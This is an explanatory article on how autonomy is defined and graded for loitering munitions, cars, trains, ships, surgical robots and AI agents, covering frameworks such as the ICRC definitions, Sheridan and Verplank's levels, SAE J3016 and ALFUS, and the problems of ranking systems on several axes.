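# Semi-autonomous systems and degrees of machine autonomy in military and safety-critical settings

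## Semi-autonomous systems and the words used to describe them

A semi-autonomous system is a machine that performs some parts of a task on its own and leaves other parts to a person. A car that keeps its lane and its distance from the traffic ahead while the driver watches the road is semi-autonomous, and so are many of the guided weapons in military service today. Autonomy here means a machine's ability to carry out a stated function without human input while it does so. This is much less demanding than the self-government that philosophers ascribe to persons, and even a crude machine can have it. Designers can choose which parts of a task to automate, so two systems described as semi-autonomous may have little in common.

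### A loitering munition, phase by phase

A loitering munition is an aircraft with a built-in warhead. It flies to an area, circles there, and then dives on a target and destroys itself. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 of these weapons. The anti-personnel and anti-armour models can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have a range of 5 to 50 kilometres. The flying time lets a crew launch before anyone knows exactly where the target is, but it also gives civilians time to enter the area before the explosion.

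Israel Aerospace Industries makes two well-known models. The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s, hunts air-defence radars by their emissions. The Harop, unveiled in 2009, carries a camera and a two-way data link. The table follows Bode and Watts's account of how both work and covers the original Harpy, before an upgrade let operators designate its targets remotely. It describes the designs as advertised, because Bode and Watts could not verify from public information when armies run either weapon in autonomous or manual mode.

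| Phase | Harop: who acts | Harop: who decides | Harpy: who acts | Harpy: who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Crew | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| Transit | Munition flies itself to a holding area | Crew sets the area and can change the flight path | Munition flies itself along a preset route | Crew, before launch |
| Search | Munition circles while the operator watches its video | Operator, who can move it elsewhere | Munition circles while its seeker scans for radar signals | Crew, before launch, by setting the frequency bands |
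| Choice of target | Operator | Operator | Software | Software, within the area and bands the crew set |
| Attack | Munition tracks the target and dives | Operator gives the order | Munition homes in and dives | Software, on finding a match |
| Abort | Munition breaks off | Operator | Munition goes back to circling if the signal stops | Software, by a preset rule |

The Harop's flight is mostly autonomous. It flies to the holding area, circles and steers its final dive by itself. The operator's role may be brief, but it includes choosing what the Harop destroys. The operator can also call off the dive and attack again with the same munition. With the Harpy, people decide to destroy any enemy radar in an area, and the software selects which one. The Harpy's abort rule responds to the loss of a signal, so a bystander next to the antenna would presumably not trigger it.

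According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), US policy reserves the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons that engage only targets or specific target groups an operator has selected. The Harop would remain semi-autonomous if a pilot flew the transit with a joystick, because the transit doesn't affect the classification, though it may take up much of the mission. If software selected and attacked the target without anyone's approval, the Harop would become an autonomous weapon. If an operator monitored the software and could halt its attack, it would be a human-supervised autonomous weapon.

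### Critical functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, calls the selection and attack of targets the *critical functions* of a weapon, a phrase it used in its *Expert Meeting* report on a gathering of March 2016. Under its current definition, given in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once a person has activated it. The weapon strikes when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. For the Harpy, the profile is a band of radar frequencies. A weapon does not meet the definition merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has already picked.

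The ICRC draws the line there because a user who hands over the critical functions cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The ICRC (2019) traced the unpredictability of such weapons to this uncertainty, and added that the problem grows as the surroundings become more complex or the machine gets more freedom in time and space.

The ICRC's definition covers much old and simple equipment, including mines, some loitering munitions, the close-in guns that defend warships, and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle. US policy on autonomy in weapons excludes mines. Other writers use much stricter definitions. *Armed Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles and the Challenges of Autonomy* (2021), published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can carry out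 a mission in a complex environment with no human support after launch, categorise legitimate targets, and break off an engagement over, for example, civilian casualties. The original Harpy meets the ICRC's definition but would probably not meet this one. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether autonomous weapons have existed for decades or have yet to be built.

### Automatic, automated, autonomous

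Engineers often classify machines by the complexity of their inner workings. An *automatic* device gives one response to one trigger, as when a warhead detonates on impact. An *automated* device follows a scripted sequence, such as "when A happens, do B". A munition that follows coordinates its crew has entered is automated in transit. An *autonomous* device takes in sensor data and chooses between courses of action to reach a goal that a person has set. A pressure mine is automatic under this classification, but the ICRC counts it as an autonomous weapon because the ICRC classifies weapons by the function people have handed over, regardless of how complex the mechanism is.

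The distinctions between these words are not sharp. Bode and Watts think a clear-cut distinction between automation and autonomy is "perhaps futile" and prefer to speak of sensor-based systems. They also see the choice of word as political, because "automation" suggests something familiar and predictable, which gives some speakers a reason to prefer it.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is distinct from autonomy. In a position paper on machine learning, the ICRC notes that air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run simple, rule-based software. As of 2023, Bode and Watts had found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions in their catalogue.

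Armed forces have been automating the phases of an attack piecemeal for about a century. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, describe a 1916 "electric dog" that chased light, which its inventor promised would guide boats and torpedoes to their targets. During the Second World War, the German and US navies fielded torpedoes that homed on propeller noise. In Vietnam, US aircraft dropped bombs that steered themselves onto bridges chosen by a person. As computers shrank, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), the US military automated more of the steps before the final run-in, such as finding and identifying possible targets, ranking them and timing the shot. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships against incoming missiles, automated the whole sequence. Sari (2026),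 in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says it entered service in 1980 and describes a system that searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement. Loitering munitions added mobility and more time to search. A homing missile can look for its target only briefly and over a small area, whereas the maker of the Harpy, a loitering munition, advertises nine hours in the air.

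### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the person's role. A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until the person approves, *on the loop* when the person watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when the person does neither. The Congressional Research Service pairs "in the loop" with the US category "semi-autonomous," "on the loop" with "supervised," and "out of the loop" with "fully autonomous."

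Writers apply the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. When a munition's software finds a tank and then waits for the operator to approve the attack, Bode and Watts, adapting a five-step table by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, classify the arrangement as "on the loop". They reserve "in the loop" for people who deliberate about the target themselves or choose one from a list. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online journal Just Security, classifies the same arrangement as "in the loop". A reader who learns that a weapon has a human on the loop therefore cannot tell whether it can fire without permission unless they know which classification the writer is using.

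The term "in the loop" also leaves unclear when a person is involved. The Congressional Research Service applies it to certain "fire and forget" missiles because a person identified the target, though that person may be involved only once, at the start.

Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that the terms also have no agreed legal standing, and it describes a strike that is hard to classify under any of them. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing three civilians. People who examined the wreckage identified a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition. The New York Times reported that operators had directed the drone to the station and that AI then selected the specific target, which investigators believed to be propane tanks. If that reconstruction is right, whether the operators selected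 the target depends on how finely one divides the selection phase, and Sari finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves.

### Capability, permission and supervision

Some of these disputes arise because people use the word "autonomous" to rate different things. They may mean what a machine can do, what its owners permit it to do, or how closely a person supervises it. The same machine often rates differently on each.

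Just Security describes the Altius drones of the US company Anduril as able to run an entire mission cycle alone, and Anduril has marketed them with an "operator on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage. The Altius could pass for an autonomous weapon based on its capability, but the requirement for operator approval makes it semi-autonomous. Bode and Watts find what they call a latent capability of this kind in many loitering munitions, and they warn that warring parties may end up using it.

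It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a weapon has been permitted to attack on its own. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts appeared to report that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish munition, to attack militias without human supervision a year earlier. The manufacturer, STM, objected that an operator performs the weapon's missions in full. But STM had previously advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes", as the ICRC (2023) recounted on its blog. Both statements could be accurate, since a weapon with two modes may only ever be used in one. Nobody has publicly established which mode the crews in Libya used. Sources differ even on the Harop. Its maker advertises a human in the loop, while Sari lists it with the Harpy among systems similar to the Phalanx.

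Supervision varies separately from both capability and permission. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene; close-in defences like the Phalanx let the user cancel or suspend an attack. A mine can do far less than the Phalanx, but it has standing permission to detonate, and usually nobody is watching it.

In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn want people to ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous. In their view, the answer depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. That seems better than a yes-or-no question, but the Altius and the mine suggest that a useful answer has to describe capability, permission and supervision separately.

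### Why anyone grades autonomy

Designers need at least a rough grade of autonomy because they cannot lay out an operator's screen or plan training without knowing which decisions the operator will face. Engineers have built much finer scales for this purpose than the three loop positions, including a well-known one with ten levels. Safety testers also need a grade, since a machine that may choose its own targets can go wrong in more ways than one that only steers. The US Department of Defense wants covered weapons tested against adversaries who adapt, according to the Congressional Research Service. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended has to stop or prompt for further input. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must be tested again.

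The grade of autonomy also affects who is responsible for a strike. The operator of a Harop is an obvious candidate, having looked at the target, but a Harpy can strike a radar that nobody has looked at. The ICRC therefore holds that the commander, when activating the weapon, must foresee every strike it might make over the whole area and period of its operation, and judge them all lawful. It considers this feasible only under strict limits on where the weapon operates and what it may attack.

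Lawmakers need a dividing line because a ban or restriction has to state which weapons it covers. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits particular kinds of arms, gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), they have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

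## Scales that rank how much the machine decides

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody at the time could build a robot to do one-off seabed jobs by itself, so the practical question was how much a computer should help the operator. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to split the work between them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, reworded the list, and the table paraphrases their version.

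| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows the suggestion or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoes or lets it happen |
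| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its program calls for it | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Some of these steps matter much more than others. Levels 2 and 3 differ only in how many options the computer offers. At level 4 the person judges a single proposal instead of choosing from a list, but still has to carry out the action. A cockpit "pull up" alarm works this way. At level 5 the computer carries out the action once the person agrees. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so it would go ahead even if the operator had fallen asleep, while a level 5 machine would do nothing. From level 7 the person learns of an action too late to prevent it, and levels 8 to 10 gradually remove the report as well.

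A person is "in the loop" up to level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6. The Phalanx, a warship gun whose user can suspend an attack already under way, falls between levels 6 and 7 because the scale has no level for a person who can interrupt an action but had no chance to veto it beforehand.

The 1978 and 2000 versions also differ at level 1, the lowest. In the original wording, the person does the whole job up to the point of turning it over to the computer to carry out, while in the later wording the computer gives no help. A text hosted by the STS Roundtable quotes Sheridan as saying in 2000 that the level descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected". Critics have since objected to ranking automation along a single dimension at all.

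### A level for each function

The ten levels mostly describe who makes a decision and who carries it out, but a computer can also do much of the work that comes before a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four functions and gave each its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The first function is acquiring information. A radar that sweeps the sky by itself automates some of this, and one that also filters out unimportant contacts automates more. Analysing information means working out what the data imply, for example by predicting where an aircraft will be in two minutes. Deciding means choosing what to do, and the ten-level list fits this function best. Acting means carrying out the choice, as an autopilot does when it turns the aircraft onto a heading the pilot has entered.

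Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help engineers choose a level of automation for each function. Engineers would first consider the effects on the people involved, such as their workload and understanding of the situation, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. A designer following this advice might automate nearly all the gathering and analysis of data but give the computer only a small role in dangerous decisions.

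Loitering munitions show what the extra detail adds. The table gives scores for the Harop and the original Harpy, based on Bode and Watts's descriptions of the designs, and for a munition whose software finds a tank and waits for the operator's approval. The scores cover only the search and the attack. They involve some judgement, so another rater might place several of them a little higher or lower.

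| Function | Harop | Harpy | Munition that asks for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Medium: it circles by itself, and the operator can move it | High: its seeker scans for radar signals | High: its sensors search the area |
| Analysing information | Low: the operator interprets the video | High: software matches signals to preset bands | High: software recognises the tank |
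| Deciding | Level 1: the operator picks the target and orders the attack | Level 7 or above: it attacks on a match | Level 5: it attacks if the operator approves |
| Acting | High: it tracks the target and dives | High: it homes in and dives | High: it tracks the target and dives |

The Harop fits the 1978 wording of level 1 well, since the operator makes the decision and hands over its execution, but it fits the 2000 wording poorly, because a weapon that steers its own dive provides some help. The Harpy belongs at level 7 or above, but it is hard to place exactly because the top levels differ in what the machine reports, which matters little for a weapon that destroys itself in the attack. The crew's choice of search area and frequency bands matters much more, but it does not affect the Harpy's level.

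Scoring the four functions separately shows that the Harop and the Harpy act with similar independence and differ mainly in analysis and decision. The munition that needs an operator's approval resembles the Harpy in every function except decision. Its operator approves or refuses a target that software has already identified, so if the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the operator begins with the wrong identification.

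A full description would need four scores for each phase of the mission. Even in transit, a munition has to establish its position, work out how far it is off course, choose a correction and make the turn.

### Who watches the road

The best-known scale is the one for cars, usually called by its document number, J3016. The standards body SAE International revised it in April 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization and kept its six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021). That edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is still current.

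The levels depend on three terms. The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to hazards, but not choosing the destination. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the system can handle, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or the car is about to leave those conditions. Either a person resumes driving or the car brings itself to a safe stop.

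| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited domain |
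| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited domain |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

A car at level 2 may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without correction from the driver. The driver is still performing part of the driving task throughout, because the designers rely on the driver to notice a stalled lorry or a missing lane marking. The system might not detect its own mistakes, and J3016 doesn't require it to.

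At level 3 the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, including watching the road. The person, whom the standard calls a fallback-ready user, may look away but must take over when the system prompts them. The system must therefore detect that it is failing or about to leave its domain, and alert the user in time. This is demanding, though the car may steer no better than at level 2. The move to level 3 also affects who might be liable for a crash, and raises the question of how quickly a person who has stopped watching can start driving again.

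The 2021 revision clarified the boundary between levels 3 and 4, which had caused confusion, the engineering site GlobalSpec reported. A level 3 system may stop the car by itself in some situations, but its design still relies on a person. A level 4 system has to reach a safe state even if nobody responds. It may operate only in a particular domain, such as a shuttle's single mapped route at walking pace. Level 5 removes that restriction.

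J3016 therefore ranks systems by how they divide the driving between person and machine, and a high level does not show that a system drives well. The slow shuttle has a higher level than a level 2 system that works on most of a country's roads. The levels also apply to individual features, so one car can have a level 2 motorway assistant and a level 4 parking system. The scale excludes driver warnings because they neither automate part of the driving nor change the driver's role.

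A manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the feature to do, so the level is closer to a statement of permitted use than to a test result. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), the previous edition, aimed to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative" and listed clarifying the human driver's role as its first purpose. A driver who mistakes level 2 for a rating of the car's quality may wrongly conclude that they don't need to watch the road.

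### Trains, ships, surgical robots and aircraft

Other industries have their own scales. Several also run from 0 or 1 to 4 or 5, but their levels don't correspond. For example, a train at grade 2 has a driver at the front, while a surgical robot at level 2 may be stitching a wound by itself.

| Scale | Steps, from least to most automated | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Cars: SAE J3016 | 0 none; 1 driver assistance; 2 partial; 3 conditional; 4 high; 5 full | Who drives, who watches the road and who provides the fallback while a feature is on |
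| Trains: grades of automation | 0 driving on sight; 1 driver with automatic protection; 2 train runs and stops itself with a driver in the cab; 3 attendant but no driver; 4 no staff needed on board | Which operating jobs staff still do, and whether they have to be on the train |
| Ships: the International Maritime Organization's earlier degrees | 1 automated processes with crew on board; 2 remote control with crew on board; 3 remote control without crew; 4 fully autonomous | Where the people are and, at the top step, whether the ship makes its own decisions |
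| Surgical robots: Yang and colleagues | 0 none; 1 robot assistance; 2 task autonomy; 3 conditional autonomy; 4 high autonomy; 5 full autonomy | How much of the execution, and then of the planning, the surgeon gives up |
| Aviation AI: European Union Aviation Safety Agency | 1 assistance to people; 2 human–AI teaming; 3 advanced automation | How much authority over decisions and actions passes to the AI |

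Trains reach the top of their scale with relatively simple technology because they cannot swerve and operators can keep people off the track with fences and platform doors. At grade 2, the driver typically closes the doors, starts the train and watches the line ahead. At grade 3, an attendant on board can look after the doors and deal with emergencies. At grade 4, the highest, the train runs without staff, which depends as much on the line as on the train's software.

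Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Medical Robotics*, proposed levels for surgical robots modelled loosely on those for cars. At level 0 the robot reproduces the surgeon's hand movements. At level 2 the surgeon might mark where a row of stitches should go and let the robot sew it under supervision. At level 3 the robot can draw up strategies, but the surgeon selects one or approves the robot's choice. This level has nearly the same name as level 3 in J3016, "conditional", but the surgeon approves the plan before the robot starts, while the car's user approves nothing and waits for a call to take over.

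The European Union Aviation Safety Agency defines three levels of AI in its guidance on machine learning, including its 2024 *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper*. Level 1 software helps people gather and analyse information or choose what to do, and the agency separates these two kinds of help, much as the four-function model does. At level 2, a person and an AI system share tasks. At level 3, the AI makes decisions and acts on them with little or no human supervision. The scale applies to the AI application, which may be a small part of the aircraft, so an airliner with a very capable conventional autopilot could have no AI level.

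In 2018, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began examining how its rules apply to autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It used the four degrees in the table for that work but has since taken a different approach. The degrees mixed the crew's location with the machine's role. Moving from degree 2 to degree 3 takes the crew off the ship but gives the ship no additional decisions, since a person on shore still steers it.

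In May 2026 the IMO adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous cargo ships. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", but its definitions do not divide that degree into levels. For each mode of operation, the owner must describe which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software performs each one, who supervises, and where those people or programs are located. The mode can change during a voyage, for instance between the open sea and a harbour.

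The Code also defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions or implementing actions, the same four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. A ship might collect and analyse radar data autonomously while an officer on shore decides whether to change course. The Code can describe this arrangement directly, whereas the earlier degrees would have described it only in terms of remote control and crew.

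Each system on the ship has an operational design domain, as in a car, but the ship as a whole also has a wider "operational envelope". If one sensor leaves its domain and the ship can still operate within the envelope, the Code classes this as a degraded state. If the ship leaves the envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers planned. A human master remains responsible in every mode and must have the means to intervene. Under the Code, crew and remote operators should also be able to take over autonomous functions at any time, whereas J3016 doesn't require anyone to be ready to take over at level 4.

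The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it does not bind governments and excludes warships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), member states will first gain experience with the voluntary version. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

### Levels for AI agents

People have recently begun to grade AI agents, programs that use AI models to take actions such as running code, browsing websites or sending messages. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces such grading back through J3016 to Sheridan and Verplank. It adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which rank an agent by the role its user plays.

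Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that has the same model, tools and task at every level. In that task, a user wants to understand the economic effects of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent edit a plan and divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
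- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's views. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over the work directly.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants confirmation of an important step.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off in an emergency.

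Even at level 5, a person can stop the agent. An autonomous weapon whose operator can only watch and cancel its attacks would probably count as level 5 on this scale, although under US policy it would be classed as operator-supervised.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it can have high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

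The level names are easy to confuse with those of an earlier scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify agents, also covers the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, which are named after the AI's role instead of the user's. In that scale, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, where it contributes only when a person calls on it, and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues use the same two words in the opposite order, with the user as collaborator at level 2 and consultant at level 3.

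Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. They acknowledge that adjacent levels may carry similar risks. For example, an agent that can earn money as soon as its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that can do so without approval.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose partly measures capability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. The evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds more and more help from a user until the agent reaches a set success rate. The amount of help determines the level, so an agent that fails alone because it is incompetent can get the same level as one that stops because its developer told it to ask permission.

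Usage data can show which roles people actually take. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analysed Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users at that time had to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

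Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every step to watching and stepping in. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, that is a move up from level 5, towards an arrangement like the Phalanx's, where the person can stop an action under way. The move is harder to place on Feng and colleagues' scale. A user who approves everything in advance looks like an observer, but one who interrupts to redirect the work has more control and acts more like a consultant. The interruption rates also can't show whether users were watching during the turns they did not interrupt.

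The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The company points out that duration is only a rough guide to autonomy, because a better model may finish the same job sooner.

Anthropic also looked at close to a million tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through outside software, on the service it sells to developers. About 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement, ranging from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for complex ones. These figures cover only Anthropic's customers, and the company used its own model to classify the actions. It could not see whether someone reviewed the results later, so the true share may be higher.

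According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users were approving 97 per cent of permission requests, and since 14 August new sessions on several of its plans have by default used an automated check instead of routine user approval. A scale based on the user's role would rate this as an increase in autonomy, however strict the automated check is, because the user does less.

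## Whether a single scale can measure autonomy

A washing machine needs no help during its cycle, so it would rank near the top of any scale that measures only how little a person does. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, use this example to explain why they wanted more than one scale. The levels for trains, ships and AI agents mainly describe how a machine and a person divide the work, and leave out how hard the work is. Several groups have responded by splitting autonomy into separate dimensions. This describes each machine more fully but makes it harder to say which of two machines is more autonomous.

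### The three axes of ALFUS

ALFUS grew out of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began holding in 2003 for people who build and use unmanned vehicles. The group at first used "level of autonomy" for its three axes combined. It later limited that term to human independence alone and called the whole profile *contextual autonomous capability*.

| Axis | What raises the score | Examples of measures |
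|---|---|---|
| Human independence | The machine does more of the sensing, planning and deciding | Share of mission time in which a person intervenes; whether the person assigns a whole mission or steers |
| Mission complexity | More subtasks, teamwork and replanning | Number of vehicles involved; share of the mission the machine can do without a prepared plan |
| Environmental complexity | Fewer workable moves and faster change | Possible moves divided by workable ones; how often obstacles appear |

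To score a vehicle, an evaluator breaks its mission into subtasks, scores the smallest ones on each measure, and averages the results up to the whole mission. Some of the measures are hard to apply. One divides the number of possible moves by the number of workable ones. An open field scores 1 because every move works, but a railway line and a tunnel through rubble can also score 1, so the group proposed adding a separate rating of difficulty. Difficulty depends on the vehicle too, since a large one can cross a ditch that stops a small one but may not fit on a narrow bridge.

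Averaging scores causes further problems. Huang and colleagues point out that a vehicle with poor perception cannot carry out sophisticated tactics, so the lower of those two scores may describe it better than their average. They also left the choice of weights unsettled. For the time being, evaluators were to weight relevant measures 1 and irrelevant ones 0. Their sketch of a software tool, however, combines scores of 6 and 8, weighted 1 and 1.2, as (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. A weighted average usually divides by the sum of the weights, which would give about 7.1. Dividing by the number of scores, as the sketch does, would give two perfect scores of 10 an average of 11.

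Most of the group thought a single overall index would be too simple, but an appendix includes one as a hypothesis. It scores each axis from 0 to 3 and adds the scores to get an overall level, so profiles of (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 0) are both level 6. If the zero is for human independence, the second profile describes a remote-controlled machine on a complex mission in difficult surroundings, which would have the same overall level as a machine that does about half the work itself.

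### Relationship, complexity and task

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, instead divide autonomy into three dimensions. The first is the relationship between person and machine (in, on or out of the loop). The second is the machine's complexity, from automatic through automated to autonomous. The third is the type of decision or function being automated. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (April 2015) uses a similar three-part division.

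Scharre and Horowitz describe the three dimensions as independent, meaning that a machine can change on one without changing on the others. A mechanical thermostat, a programmable one and one that learns its owner's habits all do much the same job without supervision and differ mainly in complexity. A munition that waits for approval could run the same recognition software as one that does not. A mine and a toaster are both simple and both work without a person once someone has set them, but they perform different tasks, and the mine's is to kill people.

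The third dimension, the type of task, is not really a scale. Scharre and Horowitz write of three "spectrums", but heating a room, toasting bread and blowing up a vehicle have no natural order. Ranking them by danger would measure risk, not autonomy. The dimension is more useful as a reminder to name the task. Scharre and Horowitz consider it meaningless to call a machine semi-autonomous without doing so. A self-driving car, for example, may do all the steering while a passenger chooses the destination.

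Both frameworks include the human role, but their definitions of complexity differ. In ALFUS, complexity refers to the mission and environment, while Scharre and Horowitz use it to refer to the machine. A mine in a busy town is a simple machine in a complex environment, so descriptions of it under the two frameworks would differ greatly.

### Pairs that cannot be ranked

If autonomy is a list of scores, one system is clearly more autonomous than another only when it scores at least as high on every item and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call this a *partial order*, because it can leave some pairs unranked.

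Suppose an evaluator scores two ground robots from 1 to 3 on human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity, in that order. System A follows a simple supply route without help and scores (3, 1, 2). System B carries out a complex reconnaissance mission over similar ground but often consults its operator, and it scores (1, 3, 2). The evaluator cannot rank the two from the scores alone, because A scores higher on human independence and B on mission complexity.

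The evaluator can force an answer by giving each item a weight and adding up the results, but the answer then depends on the weights:

| Weights | System A | System B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.8 | A |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2 | B |

A scores higher than B whenever independence has more weight than mission complexity, and lower whenever it has less. The third weight makes no difference because the systems tie on that item. A system that scored (3, 3, 2) would outscore both under any positive weights.

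Huang and colleagues raise the same difficulty with three possible designs, which score (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) for mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. Each design's scores add up to 15, and the working group had not settled whether such a total is useful to a designer. Ranking any two of these designs requires weighting the axes, because each design scores higher than the other on at least one axis.

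Adding more scores makes it less likely that one machine will beat another on all of them. If three scores were independent and each equally likely to favour either machine, with no ties, only a quarter of pairs could be ranked. With four scores, only an eighth could. Real scores are probably related to each other, so more real pairs should be rankable, but a framework with dozens of measures will still leave many pairs unranked.

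The partial order settles some cases without weighting the functions. In the scores given earlier for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, the Harpy rates at least as high as the Harop on all four functions and higher on three. The munition that requests approval falls between them, so the Harpy is the most autonomous of the three during search and attack. A pressure mine does not fit into this sequence. It detonates without human approval, so it ranks higher on deciding than the munition that requests approval, but it gathers and analyses far less information.

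### Ranks and quantities

Even an agreed set of weights would not be enough, because level numbers usually only indicate rank. Level 4 is above level 2 but does not represent twice as much autonomy, and the step from 2 to 3 may be much smaller than the step from 3 to 4.

The numbers assigned to the scores can decide which system ranks higher. Suppose the evaluator concludes that the top step in mission complexity is large and relabels the scores 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 5. Every system keeps its rank on that item. With the first set of weights, System A still totals 2.2, but System B now totals 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4 and overtakes it. Rankings based on the partial order are unaffected by this kind of relabelling because they use only the order of the scores.

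A weighted sum therefore depends on assumptions about the size of the steps within each item and the value of each item relative to the others. People who publish such totals seldom defend either assumption. The appendix to ALFUS treats every step on all three axes as equal, although Huang and colleagues say elsewhere in the document that the steps between levels need not be equal, and mention a suggestion to space them logarithmically.

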